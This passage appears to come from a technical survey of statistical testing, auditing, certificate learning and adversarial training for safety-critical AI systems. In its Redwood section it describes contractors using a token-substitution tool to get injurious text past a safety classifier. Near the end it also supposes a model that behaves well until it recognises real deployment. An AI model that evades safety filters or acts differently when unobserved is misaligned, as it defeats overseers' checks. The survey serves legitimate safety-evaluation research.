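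The savings depend on how well a surrogate model predicts where the tested model is wrong. Kossen and colleagues choose each test case with probability proportional to the loss, a measure of error, that the surrogate predicts for it. For the same precision, they needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, two standard sets of small images, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. They measured average loss, and in one case accuracy, not the probability of a rare failure.

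Choosing test cases by the tested model's own uncertainty did worse than random sampling in one experiment with a standard neural network, probably because the network was often confident when it was wrong. Choosing them with a random forest, a simpler type of model, worked best there because its mistakes differed from the network's. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that random sampling beat the weighted method on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, probably because their surrogate predicted the losses poorly.

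Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation needed for the surrogate by using a language model smaller than the one being tested and never retraining the surrogate. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends active testing to tasks in which the model generates its answer.

The tester also needs a confidence interval for the weighted estimate. Berrada and colleagues calculated one by resampling the weighted results. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues object that resampling treats the results as independent, although each choice of test case depended on earlier results. They prove that with enough labels the estimate approximately follows a normal distribution whose spread the tester can calculate. In their experiments, with up to 500 labels, intervals based on this distribution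 reached the intended 90% coverage. A test that has produced only three or four failures is a much harder case, and Ashouritaklimi and colleagues leave guarantees for small numbers of labels to future work.

### Evidence that stays valid at every look

Those intervals still assume that the tester does not stop because the results look good. E-values remove that restriction. An e-value is a nonnegative number that the tester calculates from the results, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It works like the money held by a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavorable to the gambler, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis.

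The tester multiplies together the factors won or lost on successive tests. By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check the product after every test, stop at any point, and reject the hypothesis if it has reached 20.

To support the claim that a system fails less than 1% of the time, the tester bets against the hypothesis that it fails 1% of the time or more. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, use a formula that multiplies the evidence after each test by

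1 + λ(0.01 − r)

where r is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The tester chooses the size of the bet, λ, before seeing the result. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the average factor is at most 1.

With the largest bet allowed, λ = 1/0.99, each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/0.99, so 299 passes, the same number as in the fixed plan, bring it to 20.2. But a single failure multiplies the evidence by zero, and later passes cannot restore it. A system with a true failure rate of 0.2% has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 299 tests.

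A more cautious tester can bet that the failure rate is 0.2%. Each pass then multiplies the evidence by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. The table shows how many tests each approach needs.

| Failures seen | Fixed plan for exactly this number | Largest bet | Bet on a 0.2% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | Cannot succeed | 574 |
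| 2 | 628 | Cannot succeed | 775 |

The bet on 0.2% takes 74 to 147 more tests than the fixed plans, but the tester does not have to guess the number of failures in advance.

Xu and colleagues also let the tester choose which cases to label. Cases arrive one at a time from the operating distribution, and the tester labels each with a probability q that can depend on the case and on earlier results. A labelled case multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ(0.01 − r/q), and an unlabelled one by 1 + 0.01λ. An unlabelled case therefore counts as a pass, but dividing r by q gives more weight to the failures the tester sees, which on average makes up for the failures in unlabelled cases. Again, q needs a minimum, and a lower minimum reduces the largest possible bet.

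For example, suppose a detector fails on 0.2% of images, all of them at dusk, and dusk images are 5% of the total. The tester labels every dusk image and half of the others, and makes the largest bet this allows, λ = 0.5025. A failure at dusk then only halves the evidence. Raising the evidence to 20 takes about 430 labels on average, compared with about 620 if the tester labels everything and bets on 0.2%. This saving depends on the tester being right that the detector fails only at dusk. If the detector fails on a labelled image from any other time, the evidence falls to zero and the tester can no longer make the claim, but the risk of a false claim does not increase.

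Xu and colleagues use this to adjust a system while it is in service, such as a filter that blocks harmful answers from a language model. The operator starts with the strictest setting, keeps separate evidence for each looser one, and loosens the filter only as far as the evidence has reached 20 for every setting along the way. There is then a 95% probability that the risk stays within the limit at all times. This assumes that stricter settings never increase the risk and that the cases are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. In simulations and on ImageNet, a large image collection, their rules for choosing which cases to label needed fewer labels than labelling every case or choosing cases at random.

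### What an auditor's freely chosen tests can show

Auditors of AI systems often choose test cases based on their suspicions instead of sampling from the operating distribution. Zhou and colleagues point out that such tests cannot support a conclusion about average performance, because nobody knows how the chosen cases relate to ordinary use.

An auditor can still use the tests to check a stricter hypothesis, that the system meets a performance threshold in every subgroup that makes up at least a given share of use. Zhou and colleagues set the share at 5%. The auditor picks any such subgroup, draws a case from it at random, and may switch to another after every result. If the hypothesis is true, switching gives no advantage, because every subgroup the auditor could choose meets the threshold.

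Suppose the threshold is 85% accuracy and the auditor bets that accuracy in the chosen subgroup is 70%. A wrong answer multiplies the evidence by 0.30/0.15, or 2, and a correct one by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. Five wrong answers in a row raise the evidence from 1 to 32, which is enough to reject the hypothesis and show that at least one sufficiently large subgroup is below 85%, but not necessarily which one.

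The random draw within the subgroup is essential because an auditor who writes the test cases by hand, or has a language model generate them, may be testing a subgroup much rarer than 5%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a rejection then shows a weakness, but not that the weakness affects the required share of users.

One experiment applied the method to a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% of the time in individual categories. With the threshold at 83%, the average would have looked acceptable. The automated auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. Because an auditor needs time to find a weak spot, the most powerful test in the paper divides the starting money among bets that begin at different points, so early losses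 don't use it all up. In a separate experiment with science questions and simulated errors, an auditor that already knew the weak subject needed only 15 to 25 questions.

A developer usually wants the opposite conclusion, that no subgroup is below the threshold. For this, Zhou and colleagues test a second hypothesis, that the auditor's strategy will settle on failing subgroups within a set number of tests, m. Rejecting this hypothesis means the system has passed this particular audit. They prove that before the m-th test, no valid procedure is more likely to pass a system that deserves to pass than one that doesn't, because the auditor might still find a weakness in the remaining tests.

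Passing an audit is evidence that no subgroup fails only if the auditor would eventually find any failing subgroup. In the science experiment, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a serious weakness in chemistry. A safety claim based on such an audit therefore depends on the auditor's skill as well as the statistics. It also does not cover failures confined to less than 5% of use.

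### A learner that picks its own data

A developer who trains a model on some of the data and tests it on the rest can use the ordinary interval for the test results, but the held-back data don't help train the model. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes Pick-to-Learn, a procedure that uses the whole dataset for both training and testing.

The developer starts with an initial model and an empty training set, and runs the model on all the data. If the model violates the constraint anywhere, the developer adds the point with the worst violation to the training set, retrains the model and checks the remaining data again. The process stops when the model meets the constraint on every data point outside the training set. For a two-class classifier, *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) explains that the process stops when the model gives the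 correct class a probability above one half for every remaining point.

The remaining points are not an independent test, because the developer consulted them in every round. A guarantee is still possible because the procedure would pick the same points and produce the same model if the developer removed any of the unpicked points and ran it again. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, call this the preference property. A new case on which the final model fails would have changed the picks, so the probability of failure is at most the probability that a new case changes them.

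With N data points, k picks and confidence 1 − δ, the upper bound on the failure probability is the value of ε that solves

C(N, k)(1 − ε)^(N−k) / Σ C(m, k)(1 − ε)^(m−k) = δ/N

where the sum runs from m = k to N − 1 and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k points from N. For 1,000 data points and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.45% with no picks, 2.2% with 10 and 7.3% with 50. After 10 picks, the model passes on all 990 remaining points. If those had been new random tests, the 3/p rule would have given a bound of 0.3%, so the dependence between picks and data makes the bound about seven times as high.

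Holding data back has a drawback too, because it leaves less for training. A developer who kept 300 of the 1,000 points for testing and saw two failures would get a bound of 2.1%, about the same as with 10 picks, but would have trained on only 700 points. Pick-to-Learn therefore works best when a model can learn the task from a few well-chosen examples. Paccagnan and Tirlea prove that the preference property alone cannot give a better formula, so a tighter bound would need a further assumption.

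### Calibrating a reachable set

Pick-to-Learn needs the result for every data point to find the worst violation, so it is unsuitable when each result requires a simulation that takes a lot of computation. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to a simulated race in which one drone tries to overtake another and fly through a gate. The goal is to find the set of starting states from which the drone can do this without breaking rules on altitude, angle and distance. A neural network gives a first guess at this set, and simulations correct it.

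Since the true errors are unknown, the method picks the state with the highest estimated error. The estimate is highest near the predicted edge of the set, where mistakes are most likely. Deglurkar and colleagues then add a safety margin using conformal prediction, which compares estimates with known results on a separate random sample. The margin should be large enough for the estimate to cover the true error with a chosen probability. They set this probability at 95% when two conditions vary and 85% when four do.

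Each run used 40 initial simulations, around 100 for the random sample and at most 70 picks. The guarantee depends on how many points the method picks. Picking near the boundary and picking at random needed similar numbers of simulations, so they gave similar guarantees. The accuracy of the learned set also depends on which points are picked, and sets learned from boundary picks tended to include fewer unsafe states and leave out fewer safe ones.

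The evidence for this advantage is limited. Each setting had ten runs, and the comparison leaves out runs that had not finished after 70 picks. The method recalculates its safety margin from the same random sample after every pick and stops when the margin is small enough. Standard conformal prediction assumes that the model was fixed without looking at that sample, so the real confidence may be somewhat lower than stated. The guarantee also applies to states drawn from a uniform distribution, not to the mix of states in real races.

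### Choosing a method

| Method | What the tester can decide along the way | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active testing | Which case to label next | An unbiased failure rate for the pool, and an approximate interval with many labels | Known selection probabilities with a minimum; a pool that represents real use |
| E-values with active labelling | Which cases to label, how much to bet and when to stop | At most a 5% chance of ever wrongly claiming that the failure rate is below the limit | Independent cases from the operating distribution; a minimum chance of labelling |
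| Adaptive auditing | Which subgroup to test and when to stop | At most a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a failing subgroup | Random draws from subgroups above the minimum size |
| Pick-to-Learn | Which examples to train on and when to stop | An upper bound on the final model's failure probability | Independent data from the operating distribution, with all results known |

None of these methods can derive a failure probability from tests chosen by the straddle rule. After using that rule to find the failure boundary, a tester can still run 299 new random tests. If they all pass, the 1% bound is valid regardless of the earlier search, provided that the system has not changed since the tester decided to run these tests.

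The system often changes because developers fix the failures that tests reveal. If they test ten successive versions with 299 new cases each, and every version fails 1% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one version passes all its cases. To keep the overall risk of a false claim at 5%, the tester can require evidence of 200 instead of 20 from each version, which means passing 528 cases without a failure.

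## How should training data be chosen for a model that must satisfy a constraint?

Developers who find failures usually add them to the training data and retrain the model. The alternative is to train on as much data as possible. More data tends to raise average accuracy, and a large collection may include conditions that nobody thought to look for, but random collection adds few examples of rare failures. The obstacle detector in the earlier example has 3 low-sun failures in every 10,000 cases of everyday driving, so another 10,000 random images would add only about three such cases. Dietterich recommends deliberately collecting data that cover every kind of case, including rare ones, and then checking the trained model to decide what else to collect.

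### The loop and its stopping point

Most methods of this kind follow the same loop. The developer trains a model, searches for an input that makes the model violate the constraint, labels that input with the right answer, adds it to the training data and retrains. The loop stops when the search finds no more violations. Pick-to-Learn is a version that searches only a fixed dataset.

If an exhaustive search finds no violation, it proves that the model meets the constraint for every input in the searched region. A solver can prove this, while a finite set of passed tests cannot, because the solver uses the model's equations to rule out violations in a whole block of inputs at once.

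If the search is not exhaustive, stopping shows only that this search found no more faults. The 3/p rule does not apply to inputs that the search picked, and the loop makes a clean result less informative. Suppose a model has 20 faults, and the search can find 15 of them. The loop removes those 15 and then stops, as it would if the other five did not exist.

### Certificates for control systems

The loop gives its strongest guarantees in control engineering. A controlled system is stable if it returns to its resting state after a disturbance, as a marble does at the bottom of a bowl. Engineers prove stability with a Lyapunov function V, which plays the part of the marble's energy. It is zero at the resting state, and at every other state x in the region it must satisfy

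V(x) > 0 and dV/dt < 0

so that the "energy" always falls as the system moves. Such a function is called a certificate, because anyone can check the two conditions without knowing how the engineer found it. A barrier certificate does the same job for a different claim, that the system never enters a forbidden set of states. It defines a boundary between the starting states and the forbidden ones that the system cannot cross.

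A system with one state variable is enough to show the loop at work. Suppose the state changes at a rate of x³ − kx, where the learner chooses the strength k of the controller, and the aim is stability for all x between −2 and 2. With V = x²,

dV/dt = 2x²(x² − k)

The learner starts with k = 1 and training points at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which all meet the conditions. A solver then looks for violations.

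| Round | Controller strength k | Violation found | dV/dt at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x = 1.5 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | x = 1.9 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | None | |

After each of the first two rounds, the learner raises k until the new point passes too. In the third round, x² is at most 4, so x² − k is negative everywhere and the solver can prove it. Two well-chosen points were enough for this proof, whereas any number of extra training points between −1 and 1 would have left k at 1.

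Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, use this loop with a neural network for V. The learner adjusts the network and the controller together to reduce the average of

max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, dV/dt) + V(0)²

over the training points. Each term is zero when its condition holds and grows with the size of the violation. The formula also removes the cost of labelling, since the developer can compute the violation at any new point from the equations.

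The solver searches for a state where V(x) ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0. It is "delta-complete", which means that it is always correct when it reports no violation, but a point it reports as a violation may only come very close to being one. Such a false alarm adds a harmless training point, whereas a missed violation would invalidate the proof.

Chang and colleagues found certificates for four control problems, with regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of standard linear controllers. A region of attraction is a set of states that the system never leaves if it starts there. The proof covers only starting states where V is below a certain level, set low enough that all such states lie inside the checked region. Without this limit, the system could satisfy the two Lyapunov conditions in the checked region and still swing far outside it before returning.

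The proofs have other limits. They leave out a small ball around the resting state, where numerical errors cause trouble, and in two of the four problems the researchers slightly relaxed the conditions so that the solver could finish. They apply to the equations of motion, not directly to a physical robot. Larger systems are also harder to check. The solver took about 760 times as long for a balancing robot with two links as for a single pendulum, and the robot's certificate covered a much smaller range of states.

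In practice the controllers were almost always linear. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) uses neural networks for both the controller and the certificate, and still has to verify the conditions for every state in a region. Some later methods replaced the exhaustive solver with a faster, approximate search. *PolarNet* (2026) describes one that looks for violations by following the gradient towards worse states, which makes training more efficient. This search can miss violations, so a developer who wants a proof has to run an exhaustive check on the final model.

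### Querying where the network departs from a straight line

For a camera system, nobody can write down an equation for the right answer in every situation. The training examples are the only specification, and the developer needs some other sign that the network may be wrong between them. Dietterich's thesis proposal, mentioned earlier, uses the network's departure from a straight line between its outputs at neighbouring training examples. For two such examples x₁ and x₂ and a network f, the developer finds the mixing proportion α, between 0 and 1, that gives the largest gap

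|f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)]|

The developer obtains the right answer at that point, retrains the network and repeats until no large gaps remain.

A correct network can still show a large gap. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 6.25 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, 25 metres from 20 and 56.25 metres from 30. A network that has learned this relationship perfectly still departs by 6.25 metres, at the midpoint, from the straight line between the examples at 10 and 30 metres per second. Adding a label at the midpoint confirms that the network was right, and the largest gap between 10 and 20 metres per second is then only about 1.6 metres. False alarms of this kind use up a few labels and soon stop.

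The opposite error is more serious. Suppose the system passes at rain intensities of 0.25 and 0.36 but fails between 0.30 and 0.31, as in the earlier example. If the network's output follows a straight line between the two passing examples, the gap is zero and the developer never requests a label in the range where the system fails. The method detects only departures of the network's output from that line, so it can't find a change in the system's actual behavior that the network's output doesn't reflect.

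Mixing the pixels of two photographs would also produce a meaningless image. Dietterich suggests mixing descriptions of the scene instead, such as the vehicles' positions and speeds. With many such quantities, the developer would compare the network with mixtures of each example and its k nearest neighbours, where k is roughly the number of quantities. He notes that existing methods for finding the largest gap may not scale, and he reports no results.

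### Adversarial traffic

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for traffic scenes that make a self-driving car drive badly. The search starts from a recorded scene and alters the path of a nearby vehicle, within limits on acceleration and steering. A simulator changes the car's laser-scanner data to match, and the complete driving system plans a route from the altered data. A surrogate model then picks the next alteration. The search tries about 75 alterations per scene and keeps the one that caused the worst driving.

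The altered vehicle must never cross the human driver's recorded path. That path therefore remains a valid answer in the new scene, and the developers can train on it without new labels.

The table gives the share of scenes in which a driving system called P3 collided within five seconds. The test used 409 recorded scenes and their altered versions.

| Training | Recorded scenes | Altered scenes |
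|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.5% | 32.0% |
| Retrained on recorded hard scenes | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| Retrained on altered scenes | 7.3% | 17.7% |

(Dietterich's slides call the rise from 8.5% to 32.0% a 376% increase. The rate rose to 376% of its original value, which is an increase of 276%.)

Retraining on altered scenes removed almost half of the collisions in altered scenes. Retraining on recorded hard scenes alone, which requires no search, achieved most of that improvement, lowering the collision rate to 21.1%. The remaining difference of 3.4 percentage points is about 14 of 409 scenes and could be chance. On the recorded scenes, the two retrained systems differ by about one collision.

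Wang and colleagues also ran the loop only once. They generated the altered scenes before retraining, so the 17.7% comes from scenes aimed at the old system. A new search against the retrained system would probably find more collisions. Results on scenes aimed at three other driving systems also suggest this. Retraining reduced P3's collisions on those scenes by only 17% to 22%, compared with 45% on scenes aimed at P3 itself, so less than half of the improvement carried over to failures that the search had not targeted.

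None of these figures estimates a crash rate on the road, because Wang and colleagues chose scenes with a high risk of collision. In the test, the car also plans once and follows that plan for five seconds, while the other vehicles do not react to it. *AuthSim* (2025) observes that methods of this type mostly aim to raise the collision rate, and that researchers increasingly question whether the resulting scenes are realistic. An unrealistic scene wastes a test, but it does more harm in training because the system may learn to guard against behaviour that never occurs.

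### A verifier as a source of examples

*On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (Spiegelman, Amir and Katz, 2025) uses a verifier, an exhaustive tool that either proves a constraint or returns a violation, to generate training data for image classifiers. The constraint is robustness, meaning that a very small change to an image should not change the predicted class. Active learning first selects an image for a person to label. The verifier then looks for slightly altered versions that the model assigns to another class. It excludes a small region around each one it finds, so that the next is different, and collects up to ten. All of them get the original image's label, so one human label yields up to eleven training images.

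The researchers compared the verifier with a gradient attack, which needs much less computation and changes every pixel in the direction that increases the model's error. The table shows accuracy averaged over training for two ways of selecting images. BADGE selects varied images that the model is uncertain about.

| Selection and added images | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
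|---|---|---|---|
| Random, none added | 80.8% | 72.0% | 37.1% |
| Random, gradient attack | 85.2% | 75.8% | 37.0% |
| Random, verifier | 84.1% | 76.4% | 38.8% |
| BADGE, none added | 82.5% | 72.9% | 37.2% |
| BADGE, gradient attack | 87.1% | 77.3% | 36.4% |
| BADGE, verifier | 87.4% | 78.1% | 38.2% |

On the digits and clothes, most of the improvement came from adding violations, whether the verifier or the gradient attack found them. The verifier had a clear advantage only on CIFAR-10, where the gradient attack slightly lowered accuracy. Spiegelman and colleagues suggest that the verifier did better because its violations were more varied. The gradient attack moves an image in a single direction, while the verifier can find violations all around it.

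These results measure accuracy but not robustness, which is an important omission for a safety claim. They show that violations can be useful training data, but not that the finished model violates the constraint less often. When the verifier finds no violation near an image, the program widens the search area until it finds one or runs out of time. It does not record that the constraint holds near the image, although that is the verifier's most valuable result. Training ends when the labelling budget runs out, so the finished model comes with no certificate.

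### Redwood's classifier of injurious text

Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, made an early attempt to apply the loop to language models, with people doing the searching because no solver was available. The laboratory wanted a story-writing model that would never write a continuation in which a character is injured. Its researchers trained a classifier to estimate the chance that a continuation contained an injury. The system writes continuations until the classifier accepts one, so a failure is an accepted continuation that contains an injury.

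The project's first public description, *Redwood Research's current project*, started a dispute about which continuations people should label. Suppose the system releases text only if the classifier is at least 99% sure it is safe. Redwood argued for labelling cases just above that threshold. The system already rejects everything below 99%, so mistakes on that text cannot cause failures. If the scores are accurate, text scored 99.1% safe is injurious nine times as often as text scored 99.9% safe.

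Critics replied that people should label cases scored near 50%, because the classifier learns most from each label there. They argued that a text either contains an injury or does not, so a score of 99% describes the classifier's uncertainty, not how safe the text is. On this view, the release threshold has no special importance during training.

Some arithmetic shows the strengths of each side. The last column shows how much uncertainty about the case a label removes, in bits. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

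| Predicted chance that the text is safe | Labels needed to find one injury | Would the system have released it? | Information per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | No | 1 bit |
| 99.1% | 111 | Yes | 0.07 bits |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | Yes | 0.01 bits |

Whether to label texts scored near 50% or near the threshold depends on how far the effect of a label spreads. If retraining only slightly changes the scores of very similar texts, then labels near 50% change no release decisions and Redwood was right. If a label improves how well the classifier recognizes injuries in general, then a hundred informative labels near 50% may prevent more failures than a hundred near the threshold, about 99 of which would only confirm that a safe text is safe. Neither side tested this. The choice is clearer for measuring failures, because only released texts can contain them.

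Redwood's argument also depends on accurate scores, but Redwood called the classifier "extremely uncalibrated" in the same post. A predicted 10% chance of injury corresponded to a much lower real chance.

Redwood pointed out that a system can also use any method for finding a classifier's probable mistakes after release, to reject those cases. For example, a second model that spots the first one's errors could run alongside it. Searching for mistakes to train on is then worthwhile mainly because running both models all the time would take too much compute.

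### Attack times before and after

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, addressed the shortage of failures by paying contractors to write them. The contractors first wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would miss. A language model then paraphrased these into another 12,514. Finally, contractors produced 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements. Not all of these examples were injurious. The researchers retrained the classifier after each stage, keeping the total number of training examples at 166,210.

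The contractors could submit an example once the predicted chance of injury fell below 5%, but the released system accepted text only if that chance was below about 0.18%. Many of their successful attacks would therefore have failed against the released system.

| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious texts missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
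| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Harmless texts rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Attackers needed about twice as long to find a failure, but the failure rate on ordinary text did not change measurably. The random test was too small to show a moderate improvement. By the 100/p rule, estimating a miss rate of 2 in 2,447 to within 10% would take about 122,000 injurious texts. Only 2.4% of ordinary continuations were injurious, so the researchers would have had to label about 5 million continuations instead of 100,033.

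Later in 2022, Redwood Research wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that its first announcement had been too positive. With the tool, one researcher had needed only about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough for release.

In the follow-up, Redwood also questioned whether the longer attack times showed a real improvement. The classifier had barely learned from the attacks. With an ordinary cutoff of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples held back for validation as harmless, although most were injurious. Redwood suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier recognizing signs of the contractors' methods and becoming more cautious about such text, without getting better at recognizing injuries elsewhere.

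Redwood blamed several of its own choices. It told contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier never trained on the worst failures. It also updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tool, which let them repeat tricks that worked. Redwood proposed rewarding severe failures and retraining after each of many small batches, so that old tricks would stop working and contractors would have to explore further. The classifier had 304 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A larger one would have made fewer comprehension mistakes, but the problems with the choice of data do not depend on the model's size.

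### Lost accuracy, class balance and calibration

Redwood's system rejected about a quarter of harmless texts with almost no loss in quality. Human judges preferred its continuations to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. Rejecting that many did little harm because the system can always write another continuation, but a car cannot replace the road ahead of it. An obstacle detector with the same rate of false alarms would cause unnecessary braking on about 2,400 of the 9,900 images without a near obstacle in the first example.

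The choice of test cases can also hide a loss of quality. Redwood noted early on that fewer than 1% of random excerpts from its fan fiction are at all likely to continue with an injury, so comparing quality on random excerpts mostly measures performance where the filter has little effect. Someone writing fight scenes might notice a much larger loss.

In other systems, training to satisfy the constraint makes average results worse, as it did when Quindlen and colleagues penalized unsafe errors more heavily. Retraining P3 on altered scenes reduced collisions in recorded scenes too, but it increased sideways acceleration from 3.09 to 3.29 metres per second squared, making the ride slightly rougher.

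Collecting violations also changes the mix of the training data. In Redwood's initial training set, 10% of the texts were injurious, compared with 2.4% in ordinary use, and the researchers repeated injurious examples up to five times to bring the two classes closer to balance. Repetition of this kind distorts the scores in a predictable way. If every injurious example appears k times, a model that fits its training data perfectly gives odds of injury that are k times too high:

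odds in the training data = k × odds in ordinary use

With k = 5, a text with a real 1% chance of injury (odds of 1 to 99) gets odds of 5 to 99, or a score of 4.8%. Dividing the odds by five corrects the score. No such formula exists for adversarial examples, because attackers do not write injurious texts in the proportions in which those texts normally occur.

A developer can set a release threshold even if the classifier is poorly calibrated. Ziegler and colleagues chose theirs by lowering it until quality began to suffer, which requires only that dangerous texts tend to score higher than harmless ones. But the developer has to measure the failure probability on a random sample of ordinary cases, kept separate from the training data, because a score of 0.18% from such a classifier is not evidence of a 0.18% failure probability.

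### Accuracy subject to a constraint

A developer can choose training data to meet the constraint and improve accuracy at the same time, rather than adding violations and accepting whatever happens to accuracy. In *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022) try to find the most accurate model that meets a constraint, using as few labels as possible. One of their constraints is a limit on the false discovery rate, the share of a model's positive answers that are wrong. For a text filter whose positive answer is "safe", this is the share of released texts that are harmful.

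Suppose a developer has to choose between three filters, and at most 2% of released texts may be harmful.

| Filter | Released texts that are harmful | Harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 9% |
| C | 2.1% | 40% |

Filter A is the right choice, and the developer can show this without knowing whether C is safe. About 15 harmless texts for each filter would usually show that C blocks far more of them than A, and a few hundred labelled releases would show that A is within the limit. Showing that C breaks the limit would take roughly 75,000 labels, because C's rate of 2.1% is so close to the 2% limit. The developer can rule out B with only about 50 labels, which would show that it is unsafe. It would take thousands to tell whether B blocks slightly fewer harmless texts than A.

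Camilleri and colleagues propose a method that does this automatically. It works in rounds, estimating both safety and accuracy more precisely each time, and stops collecting labels to evaluate a candidate once either estimate rules it out. They prove that a method that chooses labels for only one of the two goals can need many more of them. In one problem they construct, the number of labels grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error, if labels are chosen only to compare accuracy, but as about 1/ε² with their method. For an error of 0.01, the accuracy-only method needs a hundred times as many labels, ignoring constants.

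The full method is impractical for large sets of possible models, so a simpler version for classification trains several classifiers on slightly altered labels and adjusts each to meet the constraint. Half of the new labels go to cases selected from those the classifiers call positive, to check the constraint. The other half go to cases on which the classifiers disagree, to help find the most accurate classifier. On two standard datasets, one about income and one about credit, the simpler version needed about half as many labels as random sampling to reach a given false discovery rate.

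The guarantee for the full method allows the chosen model to exceed the limit by ε, so a developer who needs at most 2% has to set the limit lower. The guarantee does not cover the simpler version, and the experiments involved common errors, not failures that occur once in 10,000 cases. A false discovery rate, like average accuracy, can hide a rare kind of failure.

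## Can the rare failures of a language model be estimated before release?

The developer of a language model has to find out how often it fails, whatever data it was trained on, but any test before release is tiny compared with real use. According to Anthropic, evaluations cover thousands of examples, while deployment involves billions of queries a day. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a million queries would have a 99% chance of giving none in a test of 10,000, but would give thousands a day after release.

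Importance sampling and splitting should help here, but they were designed for conditions that a tester can make slightly stronger, such as gusts of wind. A prompt is a string of tokens (words or parts of words), so it can't be made slightly stronger in the same way, and a small change of wording can change the model's answer completely.

A model's answers to the same prompt also vary, because at each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software draws one at random. A prompt may produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. Testers with access to the token probabilities can calculate exactly how likely a given answer was, whereas testers of driverless cars can only estimate how often human drivers cut in.

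Someone also has to decide which answers count as failures. When there are thousands of answers, the judge is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1 time in 10,000, and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers. The tester will measure about 11 failures in 10,000 answers, and collecting more samples will reduce the uncertainty around that figure without correcting the error.

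### One prompt or all prompts

Let f(x) be the chance of a harmful answer to prompt x, or the per-prompt failure probability. If p(x) is how often users send that prompt, the failure probability over all prompts is

P = Σ p(x)·f(x)

Two models with the same P can be dangerous in different ways. Suppose model A always gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 10,000 and never to the rest, while model B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering any prompt harmfully. Someone who sends B the same prompt 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Repeating a prompt doesn't raise the chance of a harmful answer from A, but anyone who finds a prompt that produces one can publish it, and it will work every time.

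The two models also need different tests. One answer per prompt is enough to expose A, if the tester tries enough different prompts. Measuring f(x) for a single prompt takes many answers to that prompt.

### Random prompts with a fixed answer

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) began with a problem like model A's. They made the answers deterministic by always taking the most likely token, and asked how often a random prompt would make a particular token the most likely one. The prompts were strings of independently drawn tokens, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and the models were small, with one, two or four layers.

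To get reference values for the probabilities, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion random prompts for each model and type of prompt. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random testing would usually have produced no targets.

One approach, importance sampling, draws prompts from a proposal distribution that favours tokens likely to push the model towards the target. The other, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal state just before it produces its output. The better version of this second method splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but the estimate is reliable only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts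 can still depend on each other.

Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat random testing. Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find prompts that cause the failure. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code, of its prompt. No practical search could find a prompt that produces a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to calculate. They also consider a model that behaves well until it recognizes signs of real deployment, which a search might never find.

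*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies multilevel splitting to the same test problems. It splits internal states instead of prompts. Internal states are continuous, so the method can move them gradually towards failure. It scores each state by how far the target token trails the leading one. At each stage, it copies the states with the smallest gaps and moves the copies at random, while keeping them plausible under a distribution fitted to real states.

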